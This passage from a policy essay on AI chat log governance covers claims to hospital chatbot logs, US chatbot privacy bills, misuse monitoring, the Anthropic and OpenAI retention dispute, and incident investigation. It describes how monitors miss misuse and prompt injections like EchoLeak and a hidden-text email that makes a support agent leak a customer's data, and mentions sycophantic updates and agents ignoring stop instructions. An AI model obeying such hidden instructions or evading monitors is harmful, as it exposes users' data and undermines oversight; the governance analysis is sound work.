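Grace would have a good claim to a copy of the log, especially if the hospital disciplined her over the late dose. Mr Reyes could ask to see the information about him in the log, to have a wrongly recorded medicine corrected, and to stop the developer from training on his notes. The developer built the software, which supports its claim to check the log for misuse and, less strongly, its claim to train on it. Probably nobody would get a share of the profits. The Principles reserve that for people whose contribution took significant effort or expense or was hard to replace, who could not bargain for payment, and whose data made the controller exceptionally large profits.

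This theory describes the log more accurately than the other three because it starts from the fact that several people produced the log. But weighing interests is too slow for a hospital to do for thousands of chats a day. Legislators would have to turn the factors into fixed rules, which would sometimes produce the wrong result.

### Duties of loyalty

In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Yale law professor Jack Balkin compares online companies that hold users' data with doctors and lawyers, because people depend on them, tell them a great deal and cannot check what they do with the information. He concludes that the companies should owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, whoever owns the data.

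Chatbots fit his description better than most online services do. In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis compared the policies and interfaces of five consumer chatbots and found that people confide health and legal worries to companies that aren't bound by anything like professional secrecy. The existing protections are mostly promises that the companies can revise. Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for health conversations, with no training, no advertising, quick deletion and very limited staff access. Rules like these would make a vague duty of loyalty more specific.

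In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen doubt that such a duty could work. Directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, so they cannot also be loyal to users if the company makes its money by exploiting those users. Doctors, by contrast, do not earn a living by selling their patients' attention to advertisers. Khan and Pozen also worry that a weak duty would give legislators an excuse to leave the companies' size and business models alone. In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), Balkin answers that directors must obey the law, so a legal duty to users would come before profit. That resolves the formal conflict, but a company would still read the duty as narrowly as it needed to protect its income, and outsiders rarely see enough to object.

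A developer funded by hospital subscriptions has less reason to exploit patients than one that sells advertising, though it may still want their data for training. Mr Reyes is not its user, so a duty owed only to users would not cover him. Balkin's solution is for duties to pass along with the data, so the developer would take on the hospital's existing duty of confidentiality to Mr Reyes when it received his notes. It could scan the log for misuse but not train on it in a way that might expose him. Grace would be less protected, because loyalty to Mr Reyes might require the hospital to investigate the late dose.

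### Effects on other people

In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), Salomé Viljoen argues that individual claims to payment or privacy do not address many of the effects of collecting data. Companies collect data about one person largely to draw conclusions about similar people. If the developer trains on Grace's chat, its model might detect the same drug reaction sooner in other patients. An insurer might use the pattern to charge higher premiums to people who take both medicines. None of those people took part in the chat, and Mr Reyes cannot agree or refuse on their behalf. If he owned the log and sold it, the insurer's customers would be no better off.

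Viljoen would therefore give such decisions to public bodies that answer to everyone affected. Her argument explains why training needs different treatment from storage, since a stored log mostly affects the people in it. It is less clear how a public body would reach these decisions, or how quickly. A majority might also approve a use that Mr Reyes would find humiliating, so it is safer to add public approval as a condition on training than to let it replace his right to object. Trustees who act for a group of patients are another possibility.

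None of these authors considered Grace's case. The table applies their reasoning to it.

| Power | Payment for labour | Co-generated data | Duties of loyalty | Effects on other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store | The hospital, and any developer that buys a copy | The hospital | The hospital, and the developer while the service needs it | The hospital, within public limits |
| Read | The hospital and the buyer | Grace, Mr Reyes and the hospital; the developer, to check for misuse | Staff who need it for care or safety | The hospital, and researchers with public approval |
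| Delete | The hospital, until it sells | The hospital, after weighing requests from Grace and Mr Reyes | The hospital, in Mr Reyes's interest | The hospital, unless public rules say to keep it |
| Disclose | The hospital | The hospital, if the others' interests allow it | The hospital, for Mr Reyes's benefit or under a legal duty | The hospital, on conditions a public body sets |
| Move | The hospital | The hospital; Grace, for her own part | The hospital, if the recipient accepts the same duties | The hospital, on conditions a public body sets |
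| Train on | Whoever pays | The developer, unless Mr Reyes has a good objection | The developer, only if training cannot expose Mr Reyes | The developer, if a public body approves |

### Chatbot privacy bills in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, and most of its chatbot bills concern safety, especially for children. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, found privacy language less common in both state and federal bills. One federal bill, the GUARD Act, would ban companion chatbots for minors. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) identifies some privacy provisions in state bills, including restrictions on training in Tennessee, Virginia and Vermont and limits on sharing in Florida, New York and Utah.

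Three advocacy groups have written a more detailed model bill for legislators to copy. More than 70 organisations backed it when it came out in January, according to EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026). The June version, *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), defines a "chat log" to include the chatbot's outputs. Users could download the whole log in a machine-readable format, so the GDPR's question of who "provided" the replies would not arise.

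The bill would forbid companies from training on minors' chats and require consent to train on adults'. Accepting general terms would not count as consent, and refusing would have to be at least as easy as agreeing. ChatGPT's current training default would be illegal. Companies also could not sell chat logs, use them to target advertisements or, with some exceptions, keep them for more than five years. A user could sue for at least $5,000 per violation.

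The bill also forbids charging people more because they refuse to let their data be used for training. That protects users who could not afford the higher price, but it rules out the simplest way to pay people for their data, which is to give a discount to those who agree.

The bill's definition of training has two large gaps. It covers only the use of *input* data to change a model, so a developer could apparently train on the chatbot's replies alone without asking anyone. It also excludes changes that address "identified risks of harm to users." This lets a developer fix a dangerous fault without first collecting consent, but a company might interpret the exception very broadly. OpenAI could argue, for instance, that its contractors' work on making ChatGPT less flattering reduces harm. Zweifel-Keegan raises a related worry that rules about inputs and outputs may miss the hidden steps in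 between, where a chatbot can retrieve sensitive details from earlier conversations. The bill partly addresses this by also giving users access to personal data about them, including inferences.

Users would have no right to delete their logs, and people like Mr Reyes would have almost no rights. Both the hospital and the developer would count as a "chatbot provider", because the term covers anyone who makes a chatbot available. Grace, as the user, could download the conversation with his notes in it. She would also decide whether the developer could train on them, although medical privacy law might still stop her or the hospital. Mr Reyes could not see the log or refuse to let the developer train on it.

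## How misuse monitoring uses logs, and who can hold them

Under the model bill, Grace could stop a developer from training on her conversation, but not from scanning it for misuse. Developers scan almost everything that passes through their servers, regardless of account type. Most objections concern what happens after the scan, when the developer may keep a copy of the conversation on its machines for weeks and a stranger may read it because of a false alarm.

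### From a scan to a ban

Monitoring usually starts with a classifier that scores each exchange as it happens and can stop the model's reply. The classifier can discard the text after scoring it, so developers run this check even for customers with zero data retention. Other software then compares exchanges across sessions and accounts to find patterns that don't show up in a single exchange. If either check flags a conversation, a person may read it to decide whether the flag was correct.

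The developer can then warn the user, block some kinds of request, or suspend or close the account. OpenAI notes that US law requires AI companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material. With most other threats, the company decides whether to tell anyone. For example, OpenAI banned but did not report the account of the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada.

Enforcement is less precise when the developer can identify only the deployer and can't tell its users apart. If someone uses Ana's letter-writing app to draft blackmail, OpenAI sees requests from the software firm's account, and closing that account would cut Ana off too. OpenAI therefore encourages firms to attach a scrambled identifier to each user's requests, so it can act against one person without knowing who they are.

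### Why comparison needs stored data

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access and what security tools can detect. Many security professionals ask each of these questions for good reasons. The questions suggest an attack only to a person or program that has both conversations.

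Stolen credentials show more clearly why monitoring software needs past logs. A thief who has a company's API key sends requests under the company's name, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that these look ordinary one at a time. They stand out only when compared with the company's normal use, so the software needs a record of that use. It also needs past logs to catch an AI agent that keeps working after its user has told it to stop, because the agent's next action may look harmless to anyone who doesn't have the earlier instruction.

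The software therefore has to store some information, though not necessarily the whole text. It could keep a classifier's score, a one-line summary or an embedding (a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts). Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, thinks developers disagree mainly about how much original text they need besides these signals, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026).

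Signals are safer to hold than text, but their designers have to decide in advance what will matter. If a developer learns about a new kind of fraud in October, it can search September's conversations for that fraud only if it still has the text. A reviewer who has only a score also can't tell whether a worrying chemistry question came from a student. These are good reasons to keep text for a limited time, but they don't establish how long. Help Net Security observes that Anthropic argues for a "meaningful" period without claiming it has to be 30 days.

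### Finding patterns without reading chats

Anthropic built Clio to learn from conversations in bulk without having people read them (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). Claude first summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. The software then groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops groups that are too small, and a final automated check looks for any remaining private details. An analyst might learn that many people want help with tax forms without seeing anyone's form. In a test on about 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

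Anthropic's safety staff also used Clio. They found a network of accounts giving Claude similar instructions to produce search-engine spam, although the individual conversations did not look like clear violations. For this work, authorised staff could trace a group of conversations back to the accounts behind it. They also found that Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged job seekers for pasting in their own CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players for discussing combat statistics.

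Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used a similar method for *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), in which software sorted more than a million ChatGPT conversations by topic so that no researcher had to read them. Clio's privacy depends partly on a model following instructions to leave out private details. *Urania* (2025), by Liu, Cohen and colleagues, instead uses differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the results would hardly change if any one conversation were missing from the data. The results therefore reveal almost nothing about that conversation.

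A tool that hides individual users is of limited use against a lone attacker. Clio drops small groups, and differential privacy blurs the rare cases that monitoring is supposed to find. These methods can alert a developer to a new kind of misuse or to a classifier that keeps flagging the wrong people, but the developer cannot use them to decide whether one suspicious user should lose an account. They also need conversations to analyse, and Anthropic left some organisations with zero retention agreements out of Clio.

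### Ninety real alarms among ten thousand

Suppose a developer handles 10 million requests a day, and 100 of them are malicious. Its classifier catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

| | Malicious | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | About 10,000 | About 10,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | About 9,989,900 | About 9,989,910 |

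Fewer than one flag in a hundred identifies a malicious request. Ordinary requests outnumber malicious ones by about 100,000 to one, so a tiny error rate among them produces most of the flags. Catching more malicious requests would hardly change that, because a classifier that caught all 100 malicious requests would still raise about 10,000 false alarms.

Someone has to read innocent people's chats to find the 90 before the developer bans anybody. At two minutes per chat, reviewing one day's flags would take 336 hours, or 42 people working eight-hour days. Grace's chat could easily be flagged, since a question about two medicines and a confused patient might look like a question about poisoning.

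A second automated check would help. Suppose a slower, more capable model rereads everything the classifier flags, clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real cases. Reviewers would then get 81 real cases and 100 false alarms, which a small team could read in a day. But the two checks would miss 19 malicious requests instead of 10. The second model might also make the same mistakes as the first, in which case it would clear far fewer false alarms.

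Comparing sessions can similarly reduce how much human reviewers read. Five related odd questions from the same account are much stronger evidence of misuse than one, so a developer that can compare them has less need to send every odd question to a person. This is probably the best privacy argument for keeping logs. More people's conversations would be stored, but reviewers would read fewer of them. Whether that is a good tradeoff depends a lot on who holds the logs.

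### The dispute over Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring data retention for its strongest models. According to its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, Anthropic would keep prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offered these models. Its *Covered Models* lists the first two as Claude Fable 5, which was generally available, and Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners could use. Anthropic has since added four newer versions.

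The rule affected organisations that had arranged zero data retention, but not consumers, whose chats Anthropic already kept. Anthropic promised these organisations that it would automatically delete their data after 30 days, unless its safety systems had flagged the data or the law required Anthropic to keep it. Eligible organisations could also use their own encryption keys and get audit logs of access to their data.

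In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, but it called retention essential. How much retention helps also depends on the quality of the monitoring. In an October review of Anthropic's risk report, the independent evaluator METR wrote that examples withheld from the public had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. The review concerned misbehaviour by the models themselves, rather than by users.

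Anthropic says its business customers generally accepted the security argument, but that many in regulated industries still found the models hard to use. They would have had to change their contracts and tell their own customers that a new company would hold sensitive data. Some also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug safety reports, so having Anthropic's reviewers read these documents was a problem, however careful the reviewers were.

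CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* goes further, reporting that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing the data would violate the GDPR and other privacy rules. That is too strong as a general statement about the GDPR, which lets a processor keep personal data for a defined purpose and period if the contract and the controller's legal grounds allow it. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* more accurately calls such retention awkward to approve under the GDPR and the rules for health and financial records.

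On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which would compare related exchanges while maintaining zero data retention. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that Microsoft and Databricks were among the early testers. The Wall Street Journal interpreted the preview as an attempt to win over unhappy Anthropic customers.

Anthropic relented the next day and announced that the 30 days of data could stay in the customer's own cloud, according to 新智元's *OpenAI官宣：你的数据一字不留！Anthropic隔天松口：你可以自己保管* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology press. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, added that Anthropic would keep none of the data under the new arrangement. 新智元 suggests that OpenAI had hurried Anthropic into announcing something it was already working on. That seems likely, because less than two weeks later Anthropic presented a design it had developed with more than 100 customers.

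This was Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced on 1 September. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. Anthropic offers this interim arrangement for a limited time, generally for customers' own internal applications, and may withdraw it if someone misuses the models. The arrangement now also covers Fable 5.2, and some companies that build products on Claude may be able to offer the same terms to their business customers.

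The concession is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in August that retention was essential. Anthropic may have decided that it could accept the risk of a few months without stored logs for customers it had approved. If so, the risk depends heavily on who the customer is, and Anthropic could have exempted well-known, closely regulated customers from the start.

The Stack reported that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but can now do so in their own cloud accounts. CX Today's headline described the change less precisely, as Anthropic dropping the retention requirement.

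Both systems have since reached customers. OpenAI began a phased release on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a guide from the consultancy Convective. OpenAI had also promised a technical white paper for September, and its developer documentation now refers customers to an appendix of that paper. Bonifacic (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, that Anthropic's enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Anthropic's release is a public beta, as Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, and the version for Microsoft's cloud is still to come.

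Neither system covers personal accounts. Ana can't choose where OpenAI stores her own ChatGPT conversations for monitoring, even if she pays for the Pro plan.

### Two designs for a customer-held log

When a classifier flags an exchange for further checking, or a sampling rule selects it, OpenAI's system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's storage. Convective reports that these records expire after 30 days and that the customer must not set its storage to delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to each record's location, but no copy of the record.

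Anthropic's system appears to store more, because it analyses a rolling window of the customer's traffic rather than just a selection of it. For each possible threat, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The customer's security staff can fetch the case or feed it into their existing security alert software. The case contains no prompts or responses, so staff have to look up the conversation in their own records.

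| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the logs sit | The customer's Amazon or Microsoft storage | The customer's Amazon or Google storage |
| Who has the keys | OpenAI has one, but it cannot decrypt the records alone if the customer adds its own | The customer |
| What the developer learns from a flag | The category and severity | Its staff see no prompts or responses; the Safety Case goes to the customer |
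| Who reviews | The customer's staff, who can share details with OpenAI to appeal | The customer's staff |
| What is exempt | Images that a filter marks as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps and reviews; features that must save data | Features that must save data, such as file storage |

OpenAI's selection exposes less private text if someone breaks into the log store. Anthropic's fuller record should make it easier to notice a change from normal use, such as someone using stolen credentials, but it leaves the customer with a larger collection of sensitive conversations to protect.

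The company that develops a model doesn't always run the misuse monitoring. Pogorelec reports that Amazon operates the safeguards for customers who use Claude through Bedrock, and Google does the same for the version it manages. A bank that uses Claude this way has to trust Anthropic to design the monitoring and Amazon or Google to run it.

Customers pay their cloud provider for the storage and may also lose features. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that its system refuses new batches, which are large jobs that customers submit together for later processing. On the strongest models, a customer that uses its own encryption key also loses structured outputs, a feature that makes Claude answer in a fixed format. A bank that relies on that format to pass answers to other software would have to choose between the feature and the key.

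OpenAI also offers Private Retention to customers who lose zero retention on a particular model. OpenAI holds their encrypted logs on machines it manages and excludes them from human review unless the law requires such review. This protects customers less than storage they control, because they depend on OpenAI to enforce the exclusion.

**Scanning text that employees cannot read.** The software has to decrypt text to find a pattern in it. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali discusses two technologies that can prevent the developer's staff from reading the decrypted text. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of a processor, where even the machine's operator cannot inspect the data. Remote attestation lets an outsider use a signature from the hardware to check which program is running there.

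Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. Updates are one reason these technologies don't remove the need for trust. A developer has to update its scanning program as attacks change, but a new version could copy the text it scans somewhere else. Customers would need a way to check each version before it processed their data.

According to CBINEWS, Gogia thinks this kind of monitoring is feasible and that verifying it is the hard part. OpenAI's white paper can explain how the system should work, but customers would need regular outside audits of both OpenAI and the cloud providers to know that the companies run it as described.

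### If the deployer is the wrongdoer

Customer-held logs work best when the customer wants to catch the misuse. If a bank employee uses Claude to plan a fraud, the bank has good reason to investigate. But if the managers of a small investment firm are planning the fraud together, the evidence is in their own storage and the alert goes to their own staff.

The developers' classifiers still check each exchange as it happens and can block a dangerous reply. OpenAI also receives the category and severity of an alert, which it can use to decide whether to act against the customer. In severe cases, it can withdraw the customer's zero data retention and have staff read flagged conversations.

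However, OpenAI has to give the customer written notice before it does this. An honest customer deserves to know that its confidentiality has changed, but the notice would also warn the managers of the investment firm. OpenAI would have no copies of their earlier conversations, and the firm would surely refuse to share them if asked. One remedy would be to let a judge or another independent person approve a short delay in the notice when the suspected harm is severe.

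Anthropic similarly still applies its usage rules, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems to customers on the interim arrangement. Its choice of customers is probably a stronger protection. The Anthropic design group included security chiefs from some of the largest US banks, which regulators already examine and can require to hand over records. A newly registered company offers much less assurance. If developers extend these schemes to thousands of smaller firms, they will have to vet those firms or keep some power to see the text.

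### If a pattern spans several customers

Some misuse involves many organisations at once. Pogorelec describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

Suppose thieves have obtained API keys from five companies. Anthropic's software can compare all five accounts if Anthropic stores everyone's traffic. But if each company stores its own, the evidence is split across five places, each with its own encryption keys. One company's security team might then notice something odd in its account without knowing that the other four had noticed the same thing.

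OpenAI intends its system to find coordination across accounts, and OpenAI receives alerts from all the customers that use the system. It could therefore notice five severe cybersecurity alerts in the same week. Without the text of the conversations, it would struggle to tell one campaign from five unrelated incidents or five false alarms. Under Anthropic's scheme, Amazon and Google run the safeguards, and each sees only its own customers' traffic. An operation involving customers of both could look small to each company.

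Central storage has an advantage here. Part of that advantage might remain without central storage if the monitoring software sent the developer a coded fingerprint of each flagged exchange. The developer could look for matches and ask the affected customers to share the conversations. Customers could also pool their alerts. Large banks already cooperate on security through bodies such as the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, eight of whose members helped design Anthropic's scheme. A small firm outside such a group would depend on someone else to warn it.

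### If nobody reads the alerts

According to Help Net Security, customers are now responsible for staffing the alert queue under Anthropic's scheme. Gogia similarly says that OpenAI's system shifts the work of investigating to the customer.

This work could be tedious. If the 10 million daily requests in the earlier example came equally from 1,000 customers, each would send 10,000 a day. On average, a customer would get ten false alarms a day and one real alarm every 11 days. Its staff would open about 110 harmless conversations for each malicious one, and after a few weeks they would probably stop reading carefully. Anthropic's system looks for serious misuse and combines evidence across requests, so it may raise far fewer false alarms. But even a good alert is useless if nobody at the customer has the job of reading it, which could happen at a firm with only two programmers.

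The customers who helped design Anthropic's scheme wanted to review the alerts themselves because their reviewers have permission to see the documents and know the people involved. A bank can quickly find out that an employee who keeps asking about malicious software works on its malware team, while an Anthropic reviewer would have to guess from the text. The head of security at Wells Fargo said the division of work lets the bank use the models and meet its obligations to customers, employees and regulators.

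These arguments come mostly from large organisations with security departments. For smaller ones, the developer could require a named person to acknowledge severe alerts within, say, 24 hours as a condition of access to its strongest models. If nobody answered, it could restrict the account until someone did. OpenAI already learns how severe an alert is, so it could apply this rule without reading any conversations.

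Customer-held logs protect employees less than they protect employers. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags the letter Ana wrote on her work account because it mentions depression. If her employer reviews the letter instead of the developer, the person reading about Daniel's illness is a colleague who may know him rather than a stranger. Monitoring for cyberattacks and biological weapons shouldn't flag many letters about sick leave, but some of the false alarms will contain private details about people at work. Under Anthropic's scheme, customers set the access rules and audit logging for the stored logs, so Ana's employer could prevent her managers and Daniel's immediate colleagues from reading them, but neither Ana nor Daniel has a say in that decision.

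## How logs are used to investigate incidents

Developers design misuse monitoring to catch people with bad intentions, but many AI failures happen when nobody running or using the system means any harm. For example, an agent (an AI system that acts through tools such as a browser or an email account) might send a customer's address to a stranger. Someone then has to work out what happened from the remaining records. The customer, the deployer and the developer may each have some of these records, and a company that made a mistake has a reason not to share its own.

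### Three kinds of cause

After a plane crash, investigators examine the crew's training, the airline's procedures and the weather as well as the pilot's last mistake. Ezell and colleagues adapt this approach to AI agents, dividing the causes of an incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

System factors are features of the agent that stay the same whoever uses it, such as its training data, system prompt and scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to one use, such as a vague request, a tool with too many permissions or a web page with false information. A cognitive error is a visible mistake in which the agent overlooks or misunderstands something, picks a bad plan or carries out a good plan badly. Ezell and colleagues use this term without assuming that agents think as people do.

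Most incidents have more than one cause. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that had access to a user's computer and made changes that left it unusable. An investigator would want to know where the agent went wrong, whether the request was too open-ended, and why the agent had permission to change the system.

| Cause | Example | Records that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | A filter lets hidden instructions through | System prompt, scaffolding logs, technical documentation, history of changes to the system |
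| Contextual factor | An email contains malicious text | User's request, retrieved material, each tool's version, permissions and errors |
| Cognitive error | The agent treats text in an email as an order from its user | Reasoning trace, replies and actions |

Reasoning traces, actions and timestamps can help investigators work out what caused an incident. An agent's cognitive errors leave little evidence outside its reasoning trace, so without a reliable trace, an investigator can often establish what the agent did but only guess why.

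Conversation logs don't record some system factors, such as changes to a model's training. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The chats showed the flattery but not its cause, which OpenAI suspected was a combination of several training changes that had each looked beneficial. To test that explanation, an investigator would need OpenAI's record of those changes.

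Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that can read a user's email. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. The public accounts showed that Copilot's filters had missed the instructions, but not whether the model had mistaken them for a request from its user or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. Those errors may need different repairs, and an outsider would need Microsoft's logs to tell them apart. Ezell and colleagues also had no case with complete records, so it's unclear how reliably their framework would lead investigators to the right cause.

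### A leak found on day 45

Suppose an online furniture shop runs a support agent on a developer's model. A customer, Priya, opens a chat to ask why her desk is late. The agent looks up her order and searches the shop's inbox for news from the courier. It reads an email from a thief posing as the courier. In white text on a white background, the thief has told any AI system reading the email to send the customer's details to an outside address. The agent sends Priya's name, home address, phone number and order number, then tells her that the desk will arrive on Thursday.

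Nobody notices. On day 45, a caller who knows Priya's order number persuades her to pay a fake delivery charge, and she complains to the shop. The developer deletes its logs after 30 days.

| Party | What it holds on the day of the leak | What is left on day 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Priya, the user | The visible chat | Her copy, if she saved one, and what she remembers of the call |
| The shop, the deployer | The system prompt, the order database and, if the shop turned logging on, the agent's activity log | Nearly everything or very little, depending on the shop's settings |
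| The developer | The text that went into the model, including the hidden instructions, and the replies, tool calls and any reasoning trace | The model's version history, and perhaps safety scores if a classifier flagged the chat |
| The email host | The thief's email, the agent's email and delivery records | Both emails, unless someone deleted them, and any delivery records the host keeps that long |

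If the shop kept no log of its own, the email host would have the best evidence. Its records could show that the thief's email arrived and that the support account sent Priya's details to a stranger while she was chatting. The investigator could also search for other emails to the same address to find which other customers the thief had targeted.

But those records would not prove that the agent read the thief's email during Priya's chat. An employee with the password to the support account might have sent her details, or faulty scaffolding might have attached them to the wrong email. The developer's log would probably have shown what happened, because it contained both the model's input and the tool call it produced. Without it, the shop can blame the model, the developer can blame the way the shop set up the agent, and Priya cannot show who is right.

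The investigator could try to reproduce the leak by giving the thief's email to the same version of the model, with the same system prompt and settings. A model's output varies, so this would take many attempts. If the agent leaked the data in 30 runs out of 100, the email would be a likely cause. If it never leaked anything, the email might not have caused the leak, or the test might lack something from the deleted log, such as an earlier message in Priya's chat. The investigator couldn't run this test if the developer had retired that version of the model.

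The developer might have kept the log longer if a classifier had flagged the chat. Under the 2025 policy that Ezell and colleagues cite, Anthropic could keep conversations that broke its rules for up to two years. But a classifier trained to find weapons work or fraud would probably not flag an email about a desk. With zero data retention, the developer would have had no log even on the first day. A log held by the customer would not have helped either if it also expired after 30 days.

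### Who notices an incident

Automated monitors miss many failures that people notice later. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. Engineers already watch running cloud services closely for faults, so the share could be quite different for leaks. People probably report a higher share of leaks like Priya's, because the agent's email to the thief looked like ordinary business.

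People can take weeks to notice harm, especially if a criminal waits before using stolen data. A retention period based only on how long monitoring software needs the logs will therefore be too short for many investigations.

Sidhu and colleagues also reviewed the public safety frameworks of 11 AI developers, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. About half described a dedicated process for responding to and investigating incidents. Eight clearly offered rewards to outsiders who report flaws. Only Microsoft and Nvidia clearly described ways to trace problems after a model or its output has reached other companies and the public. The survey can miss practices described elsewhere. For example, the researchers found no mention of user monitoring in Anthropic's framework, although Anthropic has published detailed accounts of how it monitors users.

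Safety-critical industries also collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. If a spam filter had blocked the agent's email to the thief, Priya would have lost nothing and probably nobody would have investigated, even though the log would have contained the same evidence of a dangerous weakness.

### What to keep, and for how long

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep complete records of the inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it. The records should include times, the model version and anonymised identifiers for users and sessions. An incident report could contain a redacted version, and investigators could ask for the rest. Companies would delete the records after a default period unless an investigation needed them. That period would be longer for agents that do riskier work, such as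 helping with financial decisions or using someone's account to buy things. The furniture shop's agent would be a good candidate for longer retention, since it can read customers' orders and send email.

They also suggest strict eligibility rules for zero data retention, mainly because they could reduce misuse. Such rules would not have helped Priya, because the furniture shop is honest and would pass most background checks. So would a hospital or a bank whose agent was tricked in the same way. Eligibility should therefore depend on what the agent can do as well as on who runs it. A law firm that uses a model only to summarise documents has a stronger case for zero retention than one whose agent can also send those documents to outsiders.

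The longer the shop keeps its logs, the more customers' complaints and addresses a breach could expose. If it handles 200 support chats a day, 30 days of logs contain 6,000 conversations, and six months of logs contain about 36,000.

Sidhu and colleagues face the same conflict in their guidelines. They want logs complete enough to trace the steps that led to an incident, but they also want companies to collect as little sensitive data as possible. Removing names only partly resolves this, because attackers can sometimes still identify the people. Sidhu and colleagues leave each organisation to balance the two aims based on the risk, the technology and the law. That gives a lot of discretion to a company that may later be at fault, so regulators should at least set minimum logging requirements for agents that can move money or personal data.

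One compromise is to delete the text early and keep a short record of actions for longer. The shop could delete Priya's chat after 30 days but keep a record for six months that the agent opened a particular email at 10:42 and then sent a message to a particular address. Because both emails were still on the host's servers, that record would have been enough to connect them, though it would not have shown why the agent obeyed the thief.

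In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) of JFrog, which sells software development tools, propose something similar. They want agents' software to produce signed records that reveal later changes. In their customer support example, the record of a refund request names the model, the tools it used, the shop's refund policy, the order and the person or team responsible, but can sometimes leave out the full conversation. A signature would stop the shop from quietly editing the record before showing it to Priya, but not from deleting it, and it would not prove that the record was complete when the shop signed it. Kainan and Hershman report no results from using this design.

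Investigators can't use a log, however complete, unless someone gives them access to it. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether the developer or the deployer should be responsible for giving outsiders access. In Priya's case, the shop could say that the developer has the useful log. The developer could answer that it handles the data on the shop's behalf and needs the shop's permission to release it. The 30 days could run out while they argued. A simple rule would make the deployer answer the request, since Priya and the investigator know who the deployer is. The developer would have to preserve and supply whatever the deployer lacks.

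### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires log-keeping only for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan, and AI safety components in some regulated products, such as medical devices. A furniture shop's support agent would not normally be covered.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Under Article 19, the system's provider must keep those logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on the deployer. Both duties apply unless other law, especially data protection law, requires something different. A leak discovered on day 45 would fall well within the six-month minimum.

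Article 12 requires records of events but does not clearly require the full text of every exchange. A company might therefore comply by keeping a list of times, actions and error codes that leaves out the thief's hidden instructions.

Both duties also cover only logs under the company's control. Suppose a recruitment agency uses a tool from a software firm to rank applicants, and the firm built the tool on OpenAI's model. The software firm is normally the provider of the high-risk system, because it sells it under its own name, and the agency is the deployer. The firm must keep the logs if they are on its servers, and the agency must keep them if they are in its cloud account. OpenAI is neither the provider nor the deployer of this tool, so it could still delete its own copy after 30 days.

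It makes sense to limit the duty to preserve logs to those a company controls, since a company can't preserve a record it never had. But this limit also lets a company avoid the duty by arranging for someone else to hold the logs. Regulators could prevent the most obvious evasion by counting logs that a cloud host stores for a company as under the company's control.

None of these logging duties applies yet. The amended *Article 113* postpones them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

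### Duties to report incidents

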